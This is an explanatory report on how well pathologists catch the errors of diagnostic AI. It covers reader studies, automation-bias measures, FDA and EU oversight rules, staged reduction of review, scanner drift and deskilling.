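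People who know that a patient later developed cancer may also see abnormalities more readily. In a Polish audit, Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (*Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, 2023) reduced this risk by mixing each suspect slide with two others and having three pathologists read the set independently. A hospital could do the same when a grade 1 meningioma returns unexpectedly soon.

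The 10% rule is a weak safeguard against missed cases. A random 10% sample includes only about a tenth of them, and rescreening misses many of those. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, cite a trial in which rescreening caught only 30% of the misses when even the mildest abnormalities counted, and none when only more serious ones did. At the 30% rate, rescreening a random 10% of cases would catch about three of every 100 misses.

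Poor rescreening also makes laboratories overestimate their sensitivity (another name for recall). Suppose a laboratory finds 80 of 100 abnormal slides. If it rescreens every negative slide and catches 30% of the 20 misses, it finds six more and calculates its sensitivity as 80/86, or 93%, instead of the true 80%. Renshaw and colleagues report that most US laboratories measured their sensitivity at well above 95%, while large blinded studies measured it at around 80%.

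*Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that laboratories spent about 60 seconds rechecking each slide they had read as negative or inadequate, instead of rescreening a sample at normal speed. Earlier research had found this as effective at preventing misses as rescreening 10% of slides at normal speed. At least two laboratories also slipped in slides with known abnormalities to see whether staff caught them on the second look.

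Another approach is to do the quick look first. Renshaw and colleagues studied 51,792 smears at a Montreal laboratory, where one technician spent 45 to 90 seconds on each slide and recorded whether it needed review. A different technician then screened the slide fully without knowing the first result. The team tested the quick look against the abnormal slides that full screening found, so they could correct for what the quick look missed.

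Suppose full screening finds 90 abnormal slides and the quick look had flagged 45 of them, a sensitivity of 50%. The quick look also flagged five abnormal slides that full screening missed, so the apparent false-negative rate of full screening is 5/95, or 5.3%. Since the quick look catches only half of the abnormal slides, the corrected rate is twice as high, at 10.5%. The laboratory's sensitivity, estimated this way, was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. Individual technicians' sensitivity ranged from 64% to 100%, though some had read only a few hundred slides.

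Tumour grading could borrow this design, with the pathologist taking the quick look and the AI doing the full search. Suppose that over a month, pathologists first mark the mitoses they see in some fields, and the AI then independently finds 100 confirmed mitoses in the same fields. The pathologists marked 67 of those 100, plus ten that the AI missed. If they find about 67% of all mitoses, the AI probably missed about 10/0.67 = 15, so its recall is about 100/115, or 87%. The marking used for this estimate also helps the patients whose tumours are being graded.

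The estimate will be too high if the AI and the pathologists overlook the same cells. An extra stain can test for that. Aubreville and colleagues used one to set the correct answers for MIDOG. They washed the H&E dyes off their slides and applied a stain for phosphohistone H3, a protein marker of dividing cells. Pathologists still had to compare the two images, because the stain also marks some cells too early in division to recognise on H&E. Staining every case would add cost and delay, but a hospital could stain a random sample and count the mitoses that both the pathologist and the AI missed.

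## Measuring whether reviewers catch the AI's errors

Measuring how often an AI misses mitoses doesn't show how often pathologists catch its mistakes. The usual test compares pathologists' average accuracy with and without AI. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, report that balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis) rose from 88.5% to 95.1% when pathologists used their model, BRAVE. A rise of that size could mean that, in every 100 cases, the AI helped pathologists correct about seven errors and caused none, or that it helped them correct 11 but led them to misdiagnose four patients they would have diagnosed correctly alone.

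### Comparing each judgement with and without AI

A study can tell these possibilities apart only by comparing the same person's judgements of the same case with and without the AI. Each pathologist judges the cases alone, waits several weeks to forget most of them, and judges them again with the AI. In a *crossover* study, half of the pathologists use the AI first, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of practice on the cases for a benefit of the AI.

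*A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind with LitePath, a small model that runs on cheap hardware. Four pathologists judged 120 lung tumours with and without AI, four weeks apart. Half of the tumours had started in the lung and half had spread there from elsewhere. Each pathologist's two judgements of a tumour fall into one of four categories.

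| Pathologist | Right both times | Wrong alone, right with AI | Right alone, wrong with AI | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior 1 | 85 | 25 | 9 | 1 |
| Junior 2 | 84 | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Senior 1 | 109 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Senior 2 | 111 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The first junior's accuracy rose from 78.3% to 91.7%, a net gain of 16 cases even after nine new errors. With the AI, the two juniors misdiagnosed about 9% of the cases they had got right alone, and the two seniors misdiagnosed about 2%. Cai and colleagues also separate missed metastases from lung tumours mistaken for metastases. A meningioma study should likewise separate grades that are too low from grades that are too high, because the two errors harm patients in different ways.

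The four categories don't record whether the AI was right, so they can't show whether it caused the new errors. People also change their minds without any advice. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solve part of this problem in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* by recording the AI's answer too. In their crossover trial of the model, PulmoFoundation, eight pathologists each judged 658 lung cases twice, once with AI and once without, again four weeks apart. That gave 5,264 pairs of judgements.

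| Alone | With AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4,327 | 22 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 473 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 324 | 82 |

With AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and the median time per case fell from 95 seconds to 76. Pathologists changed 32 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, but the AI was right in 20 of those cases, so bad advice can't explain them. Those 20 were probably slips, or close cases that the pathologist judged differently the second time. Some of the 12 changes made after wrong advice may have the same explanation. To find out how many, a study could have some pathologists judge the cases twice without AI.

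### Finding enough cases where the AI is wrong

The 120 judgements in the right-hand column of that table cover only 15 cases, because eight pathologists judged each case. All of the trial's evidence about wrong advice comes from those 15 cases. At the same error rate, a study would need nearly 4,400 cases to include 100 on which the AI was wrong.

Researchers can collect enough AI errors faster by running the AI on an archive and picking extra cases that it gets wrong. But participants who notice many mistakes may become warier than they would be at work. The study should therefore keep wrong advice in the minority and report results separately for right and wrong advice, so that a hospital can combine them using its own AI's error rate. Researchers can also invent wrong advice, but made-up errors may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's real ones.

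Choosing cases that people once got wrong makes unaided experts look worse than they are. Liu and colleagues tested FOCUS, their model for brain tissue frozen during surgery, with six neuropathologists and 243 cases. In 66 of these, the diagnosis made during the operation had differed from the final one. Working without the AI, the three senior neuropathologists did worse than the three juniors on those 66 cases, although they did better on randomly chosen ones. The selection may explain this, since it favours tumours that look like something else to experienced pathologists. Such cases are still useful for testing whether the AI can correct experts.

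### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure is how often wrong AI advice overturns a reviewer's correct judgement, but the rate depends heavily on the denominator. In the PulmoFoundation trial, this happened 12 times, which is 0.2% of all judgements, 10% of those where the AI was wrong, and 35% of the 34 where the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right alone. A vendor could truthfully quote the 0.2%, but the 35% is the most useful for judging oversight, because only in those 34 did the pathologist have a correct judgement to lose.

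Two other measures separate the use of good advice from resistance to bad advice:

relative AI reliance = wrong judgements that good advice corrected / all wrong judgements that met good advice

relative self-reliance = right judgements that survived bad advice / all right judgements that met bad advice

For PulmoFoundation, relative AI reliance was 473 / (473 + 324), or 59%, and relative self-reliance was 22 / (22 + 12), or 65%. An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignored it would score the reverse, so a study needs to report both. The 65% is imprecise. Even if the 34 judgements were independent, the true value could plausibly lie between 48% and 79%.

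When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the AI. This is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI estimates 60%, and the pathologist settles on 52%. The weight given to the AI's advice is (52 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.6. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means the pathologist adopted it completely. If the pathologist had instead moved away from the AI's estimate, to 30%, the weight would be −0.5. If the AI had also estimated 40%, the weight would be undefined because the denominator would be zero.

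Some researchers use a version that always stays between 0 and 1:

|final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

It also gives 0.6 in the first example. But for the pathologist who moved from 40% to 30%, it gives 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, which looks like mild agreement.

Neither version shows whether moving was a good idea. If the true figure was 60%, the pathologist who went from 40% to 52% should have moved further, and if it was 40%, the AI did harm. The best weight depends on who is more accurate. For two independent estimates that are right on average, it is

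s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the typical size of the person's error and a is that of the AI's. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the person's errors are typically twice as large, it is 0.8. People tend to give other people's advice a weight of only about 0.3, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, though general practitioners judging cancer risk gave an AI's advice about 0.54.

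### Twenty-eight experts and an unreliable AI

Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment, in which experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells, shows how these measures work with realistic AI errors. The percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff, and 15 of them had more than 15 years' experience. The team trained the AI on only one of the three image collections, so it was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the others. Participants assessed 20 images both alone and with the AI, each time with a ten-second countdown on half of the images to add time pressure.

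With the AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The team then checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing and so the point where the estimate affects a clinical decision. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants followed the AI across that threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and making a new one in 38. Following the AI in these cases therefore caused more mistakes than it corrected, even though the AI reduced the average error.

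The 38 new mistakes among 560 estimates give an automation bias rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. The AI was right for many of those estimates, so participants who were right and then saw wrong advice must have followed it more than 7% of the time. However, some of the 38 mistakes may have little to do with the AI. A participant could cross the cutoff by estimating 24% one day and 27% two weeks later, and no participants repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

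In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. There were 19 cases in 280 with a countdown and 19 in 280 without it. The resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4, and the weight of advice in these cases was higher, at 0.65 against 0.58. With so few cases and such widely varying errors, both differences could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger across all estimates, where time pressure raised the average weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). A countdown on each image is a crude imitation of a busy day, when the pressure comes from the number of cases still waiting.

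More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Participants relied on it more when they felt more confident in their assisted answers, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that they checked independently. Participants gave poor advice less weight than good advice, but they could not ignore it completely.

### When the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake

The overturn rate leaves out cases where the reviewer was already wrong and the AI agreed. Suppose a meningioma has five mitoses in ten fields, and the pathologist and the AI both count three. The rate misses this error because the pathologist didn't change a correct answer, but the AI's agreement removes the pathologist's reason to look again.

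In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in the same experiment. They took cases where the expert's first estimate was off by more than five percentage points and compared AI advice close to that estimate with advice further from it. The close advice was also wrong, in the same direction.

| | AI within 15 points of the expert | AI further away |
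|---|---|---|
| Weight of the AI's estimate in the final answer | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the expert's own first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Experts gave the AI more weight when it shared their mistake, and they felt surer of the result. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs. The size of the effect is uncertain, because when an expert's first estimate and the AI's are nearly identical, it is hard to tell which one influenced the final answer. The team also kept only those close cases where the final answer was still wrong in the same direction, which leaves out experts who corrected their mistake. Time pressure seemed to weaken the effect, perhaps because hurried experts followed the AI whether or not it agreed with them.

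Shared mistakes can far outnumber overturned judgements. In the PulmoFoundation trial, pathologists working alone were wrong 17% of the time overall but 72% of the time on cases the AI got wrong, so their agreement with the AI was weak evidence that it was right. The AI alone was wrong in 2.3% of judgements. If its errors had been independent of the pathologists', it would have been wrong in about 0.5% of the judgements where an unaided pathologist agreed with it. The actual figure was about 1.9%.

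A similar pattern appears elsewhere in medicine. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study.

### Whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice

The medical evidence on whether explanations help reviewers catch an AI's bad advice is not encouraging. In a study by Wysocki and colleagues, clinicians deciding whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital used the AI's explanations to justify decisions they had already made, and did not change their minds when the explanations contradicted them. In the tumour-cell experiment, participants could see examples of what the AI considered a tumour cell and switch on coloured dots marking every cell it had detected. This information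 was available for all 38 of the overturned judgements. However, the experiment had no group without explanations, so the explanations may still have prevented some errors.

A proper test would give explanations to some doctors and not others, include both right and wrong advice, and report both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. If a study reports only self-reliance, an explanation that just makes people more sceptical can look like a success. If an explanation had raised relative self-reliance in the PulmoFoundation trial by ten percentage points and lowered relative AI reliance by the same amount, pathologists would have kept about three more correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong, but missed about 80 more corrections when it was right.

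### People who improve but stay below the AI

Leiby, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *iSight*, asked eight pathologists, half of them residents, to describe protein stains in 100 images from the Human Protein Atlas, a public collection. For each image, the pathologists recorded where in the cell the stain appeared, how strong it was and what share of cells it covered. Immediately afterwards, they saw the iSight model's answers and could revise their own.

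| | Pathologists alone | Pathologists after seeing the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 68% | 70% | 79% |
| Strength | 57% | 60% | 70% |
| Share of cells | 52% | 56% | 68% |

Pathologists improved on all three tasks, but by only 18% to 25% of what they would have gained by copying the AI every time. When their answers differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer 221 times out of 820 (27%). Leiby and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to overrule their first judgement.

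The order of the steps may have contributed, because recording an answer first protects the pathologist's independent view but may also make that view harder to give up. Asking for a revision immediately helps researchers because it leaves no gap of weeks in which people could change their minds for other reasons.

The AI's lead may also be exaggerated. It learned from more than ten million images with labels from the same atlas that supplied the correct answers, so it had learned the atlas's labelling patterns, including any questionable ones. Leiby and colleagues say that the labels may not be an absolute gold standard.

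PulmoFoundation shows the same ranking with a smaller gap. Pathologists reached 83.2% alone and 91.7% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 97.7%. If we treat the assisted pathologists as reviewers of the AI, they corrected 26 of its wrong answers and replaced or rejected 344 right ones.

### What a reviewer adds to a stronger AI

Let e be the AI's error rate, s the share of its wrong answers that reviewers put right, and h the share of its right answers that they spoil. Review improves overall accuracy only if

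e × s > (1 − e) × h

In the PulmoFoundation trial, reviewers corrected 26 of the AI's 120 wrong answers (s = 22%) and changed 344 of its 5,144 right answers to wrong ones (h = 6.7%). At these rates, review would improve on the AI alone only if the AI were wrong in more than about 24% of cases. If reviewers changed only 0.1% of right answers to wrong ones and still corrected 22% of wrong answers, review would help whenever the AI's error rate was above about 0.5%.

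Review could still be worthwhile, because some errors do more harm than others. With the trial's figures, the errors it removed would have to be on average more than 13 times as harmful as those it added. That may be true in some settings. Surgeons generally avoid removing large amounts of a brain lymphoma, so a false diagnosis of lymphoma can leave a patient with a tumour that should have been removed. On a set of 102 slides, FOCUS alone found 96.3% of the lymphomas, more than the seniors (91.4%) or juniors (94.7%) did with its help. But its accuracy was only 90.2%, so it must also have called seven of the 21 other lesions lymphoma. A reviewer who caught those seven errors might do more good than one who found another lymphoma. However, Liu and colleagues report that the AI's help sometimes led to false diagnoses of lymphoma, so hospitals can't assume that reviewers will catch them.

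Another reply is that an AI's average accuracy depends on which cases are in the test, and reader studies mostly use the kinds of case the AI was trained on. For example, Liu and colleagues left rare brain tumours out of their diagnostic categories. Even on familiar tasks, an AI can be less accurate in later patients. PulmoFoundation can also predict from a lung tumour whether the cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. Its AUC for this task was 0.975 in the original test but 0.849 in later patients at the hospital where the team ran its trial, and it wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none.

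Suppose an AI is right in 98% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, while pathologists are right in 90% and 80%. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, the AI averages 94.2% and the pathologists 89%. Giving the AI the familiar cases and the pathologists the unfamiliar ones would raise accuracy to 96.2%. The pathologists can therefore improve accuracy even though they are worse on average, provided they keep their skills and someone can tell which cases are unfamiliar.

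The AI's confidence may help with that. In the PulmoFoundation trial, all 15 cases that the AI got wrong were in the third where it was least confident. It made no mistakes in the other 416, where pathologists were wrong about 6% of the time even with its help. By the rule of three, its true error rate in such cases is probably below 0.7%, as long as future cases resemble these. But a model can be confident and wrong about a disease that was not in its training data, and a trial of common diagnoses won't reveal this.

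Accountability is a separate reason for review. A patient whose tumour was graded wrongly can ask a pathologist how it happened, and the pathologist can answer for it. This justifies making someone responsible, but it doesn't show that checking every case makes the grades more accurate. A pathologist could also take responsibility for choosing the AI, testing it on local slides and deciding which cases need a full review.

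Guo and colleagues propose a compromise in which one pathologist still signs every case, but a confident AI finding of cancer replaces the second pathologist's review. Among later patients at their hospital, this would have applied to 68.8% of biopsies, with a precision of 100%, and to 83.0% of samples frozen during surgery, with a precision of 99.1%. The team set a precision target of at least 99% in advance, but chose the confidence cut-offs that met it on these same patients. The cut-offs were therefore bound to look safe, and a hospital should test them on new patients before giving up the second review.

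## Keeping human review working in routine care

A reader study lasts a few weeks and uses slides the researchers chose. In routine care, the same kind of review has to work for years, while the laboratory replaces its equipment and the number of cases grows. Regulators set conditions on some of these AI tools before hospitals can use them, but most concern the software's design.

### US rules on software that gives advice

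In the US, the rules depend on whether software counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

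- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so not rely primarily on the software.

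xPath would fail the condition on images. The FDA counts pathology images as medical images, and one of its examples of a device is software that counts cells on digital slides. Making the evidence easy to check can therefore free a text-based tool from device regulation, but not a tool that reads slides.

The FDA distinguishes between software that analyses an image and software that reasons from a person's reading of it. It does not intend to enforce device rules on software that takes a radiologist's findings and drafts a summary for a radiology or pathology report, including a diagnosis based on guidelines. If the same software also analyses the image, it is a device. By that logic, a program that applies the WHO rule to findings a pathologist has typed in might not be subject to device rules, but xPath's mitosis detector would be.

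The FDA's advice on independent review is useful even for tools that can't qualify for the exemption. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the inputs, the algorithm, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also show what is unknown about the patient, including missing or corrupted inputs. A meningioma tool, for example, would show that a genetic test has not been done. To avoid overload, developers should put the most important information first and make further detail available, which is similar to providing evidence on demand.

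The FDA replaced the 2022 version of this guidance on 6 January 2026, then issued the current version on 29 January with only a minor correction. Critics had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, identifies two main changes. Software that gives only one recommendation can now avoid enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate, whereas the 2022 version required more than one. The FDA also now accepts some risk scores, such as a long-term estimate of heart disease risk.

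The revision also moved the discussion of automation bias to the condition on independent review. The FDA argues that urgency increases the bias because the user has no time to consider other information, and that software for time-critical decisions therefore fails this condition. Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern with a single paper from 2004. Later studies of pathologists, including the one that measured a 7% rate, leave little doubt that the bias exists. The link with urgency is less certain, because a countdown in that study did not make the bias more frequent.

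### What the EU requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act classes many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output and override it. Developers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

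Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this duty will be hard to enforce. They also criticise the Act for concentrating on developers, because automation bias depends on the setting as well as the system's design. A developer can put a warning on the screen but can't decide how many cases a hospital gives each pathologist. Awareness of the bias may not be enough. In the mitosis experiment by Gu and colleagues, participants saw a warning to rely on their own judgement, and some still accepted the AI's false detections.

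The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that lawmakers rejected a proposal to move devices to the part of the Act where most of its requirements do not apply directly.

The Omnibus still allows exceptions. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, and in those areas it can limit the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later sales of the same model. A grading tool first sold in July 2028 could therefore still be on sale in 2032 without meeting Article 14 if its design had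 not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives developers a reason to avoid major redesigns, even when a redesign would make errors easier to catch.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty on staff training. Developers and hospitals must support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

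The 2028 date may not be final, because the EU is also reforming its medical device laws. The TÜV association, whose members test and certify products, warned in September that this reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act after all (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's committee kept most of the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

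Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance requires developers to measure how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch. The US exemption depends on what the software is *intended* to let a professional do, and the FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". The FDA can ask for more when it reviews a device, but the guidance does not cover those requirements. In the EU, the word "effectively" could justify asking for results, but Article 14 sets no measure or threshold. Relative self-reliance would be a suitable measure. Without such a requirement, a hospital has to ask the developer for the figure or measure it itself.

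### Reducing review in stages

A hospital that trusts an AI more over time can reduce its checks gradually. Becker's Hospital Review described such a plan in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments from a short list without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient. From then on, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

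By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without an error would put the error rate below about 3%, and 500 would put it below 0.6%, assuming that the doctor recognises every error. For the first 100 patients, the doctor approves prescriptions in advance and can stop a mistake, but once review moves to afterwards, the patient may have already started treatment when the doctor finds it.

The value of the weekly sample depends on its size. Suppose the doctor checks 20 random prescriptions a week. If a share p of all prescriptions is wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

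| True error rate | Chance of an error in one week's sample | Weeks needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 150 |
| 1% | 18% | 15 |
| 5% | 64% | 3 |
| 10% | 88% | 2 |

The sample would reveal a serious failure within a few weeks but could miss a rare error for years.

Gradual changes are also hard to notice. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, 1% of them wrong, and a software update raises the rate to 3%. The clinic investigates whenever a week's sample contains two or more errors. Before the update, this rule would cause a false alarm about once a year. Afterwards, the chance of an alarm is only 12% a week, so the clinic would wait about eight weeks on average, while the AI wrote around 50 wrong prescriptions, 33 more than without the update. Adding up errors over several weeks would shorten the wait somewhat. Reviewing every prescription for a week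 after each update would shorten it far more, because 200 prescriptions would contain about six errors.

Utah had already started a similar pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Accounts differ on how doctors review the renewals. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Counting by drug class is safer, because an AI that handles blood pressure tablets well may do badly with another class.

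In May, Doctronic published results from the first five months of its Utah pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with doctors, but the sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic. Utah has begun an independent review.

A pathology laboratory that copied this approach would need to count the grade 3 tumours in its test, as well as the total. In the series of 97 meningiomas described at the start, only six were grade 3. If the AI graded 100 similar tumours without a mistake, the laboratory could be fairly confident about the AI's overall error rate. But with only six grade 3 tumours in the test, an AI that misses 39% of such tumours would still have about a 5% chance of grading all six correctly. The laboratory could add archived grade 3 tumours to the test, or keep full review for any case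 near the grade 3 threshold.

### New scanners, new stains and new patients

An AI that passed its first tests can get worse without any change to its software if the images or patients change. Engineers call such changes *drift*. A new scanner may render colours differently, a new batch of dye may stain nuclei more faintly, or a hospital may start to receive difficult cases from elsewhere.

Prospective testing, or running the AI on new patients as they arrive, can reveal problems that testing on a fixed set of slides misses. Guo and colleagues found that PulmoFoundation's predictions of spread to the lymph nodes became much less accurate in later patients. They could measure the drop because they could compare the predictions with what doctors found in the lymph nodes. Their plan to let confident AI findings replace a second pathologist looked safe in later patients, but this was a calculation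 of what would have happened, and pathologists may read slides differently once they know nobody will check their work.

Meningioma grading rarely provides a definite answer so quickly, so a laboratory may have to monitor the AI's output instead. In the series of 97 cases, about 26% were grade 2 or 3. If a new scanner caused the AI to miss mitoses, that share might fall to 18%. The laboratory would need around 120 cases to have about an even chance of distinguishing a fall of that size from ordinary variation. A hospital with two meningiomas a week would take more than a year to reach that number.

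Reference slides give a faster answer. Suppose a laboratory keeps a set of slides with 500 known mitoses, and its AI normally finds 420 of them. After installing a new scanner, the laboratory scans the slides again and the AI finds 375. Recall has fallen from 84% to 75%, far more than chance would explain, and the laboratory can detect this before using the scanner on any patient's slide. To test a new dye, technicians need to cut fresh sections from stored tissue and stain them, because the old slides are already stained. The new sections won't contain all the known mitoses, so a pathologist has to mark the mitoses in them again.

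### When reviewers run out of time

Even a well-designed review process can fail if pathologists have too many cases. In the PulmoFoundation trial, the AI cut the median time per case by a fifth. A manager could use the time saved to give each pathologist 25% more cases, which would leave no extra time for checking the AI. An independent search of ten high-power fields takes about five minutes, so searching 12 tumours takes about an hour. If the hospital doesn't schedule that hour, pathologists will probably skip the search on the busiest days.

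The FDA's test for urgency does not cover time pressure from a heavy workload. It depends on whether the software is intended for a time-critical decision, and grading a meningioma usually isn't one. But a pathologist with 40 cases waiting may have as little time to think as a doctor in an emergency department.

Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, recommends that pathologists record their own assessment before seeing the AI's, and that training include cases where the AI is clearly wrong. Casu is a doctor and co-founder of a company that sells AI software for pathology. The advice is plausible, but the article reports no trial of either measure in a working laboratory. Recording an assessment first takes time, and a hurried pathologist could enter a guess just to reveal the AI's answer. A laboratory could look for signs of this by checking whether first assessments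 become quicker and less accurate over the working day.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who relies on an AI every day may become worse at the work the AI does. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

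*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021.

| | Before routine AI use | After routine AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
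| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The fall of six percentage points means doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for the fall. After adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced.

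According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, and it seems unlikely that doctors this experienced forgot how to recognise an adenoma within a few months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's signal and searched less carefully when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest an effect on doctors' "behaviour". The distinction matters because a change of habit may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

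The AI may also not have caused the fall in unaided detection. Once the centres had the software, they randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, but that doesn't make the periods before and after its introduction comparable. Workload or the mix of patients could have changed at the same time, and adjusting for age and sex would not fully correct for that. With only 19 doctors, a few could account for much of the fall. A stronger study would introduce the AI at randomly chosen centres and track unaided detection both there and at centres without it.

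In contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a "reassuring signal" for colonoscopy with AI. Doctors might learn from the AI if it repeatedly shows them lesions they would have missed. Some doctors may learn this way while others leave the search to the AI and lose skill. Casu writes that research has documented deskilling in pathology too, but does not name a study.

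Even a moderate drop in the pathologist's recall would weaken the independent search that protects against the AI's misses. In the earlier example of a tumour with 22 mitoses, that search raised the chance of finding the 20 needed for grade 3 from 30% to 89%. If the pathologist's recall fell from 66.7% to 50%, the chance would be only 75%.

A laboratory can check whether pathologists' recall is falling by having each of them mark a set of images without AI every three months. It could use a set similar to Gu and colleagues' 48 fields, which took people about 25 minutes to mark. Chance alone could easily move one person's result by ten percentage points, but the average of ten pathologists would show a fall of five points fairly reliably. The laboratory should use new images each time, so that people don't learn the answers, and should match the sets for difficulty.

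### What a laboratory should log

Casu suggests that laboratories track "who overturned whom" and whether the person or the AI was right. To do that, the software has to save the pathologist's first answer, the AI's answer and the final one. The table lists these and other useful records.

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The pathologist's grade before seeing the AI's | Whether the AI changed the decision | A hurried pathologist may enter a guess |
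| Overrides, with a short reason | Mistakes that the AI repeats | Some overrides reject correct findings |
| Evidence opened | Findings that nobody checks | A person can open a picture without studying it |
| Time spent on the case and its evidence | Days when review becomes rushed | Easy cases are quick, and people leave screens open |
| Later corrections | Errors that the reviewer accepted | Nobody corrects a case that nobody looks at again |
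| Versions of the AI, scanner, stain and grading rule | When a change in results began | Several things may change in the same week |

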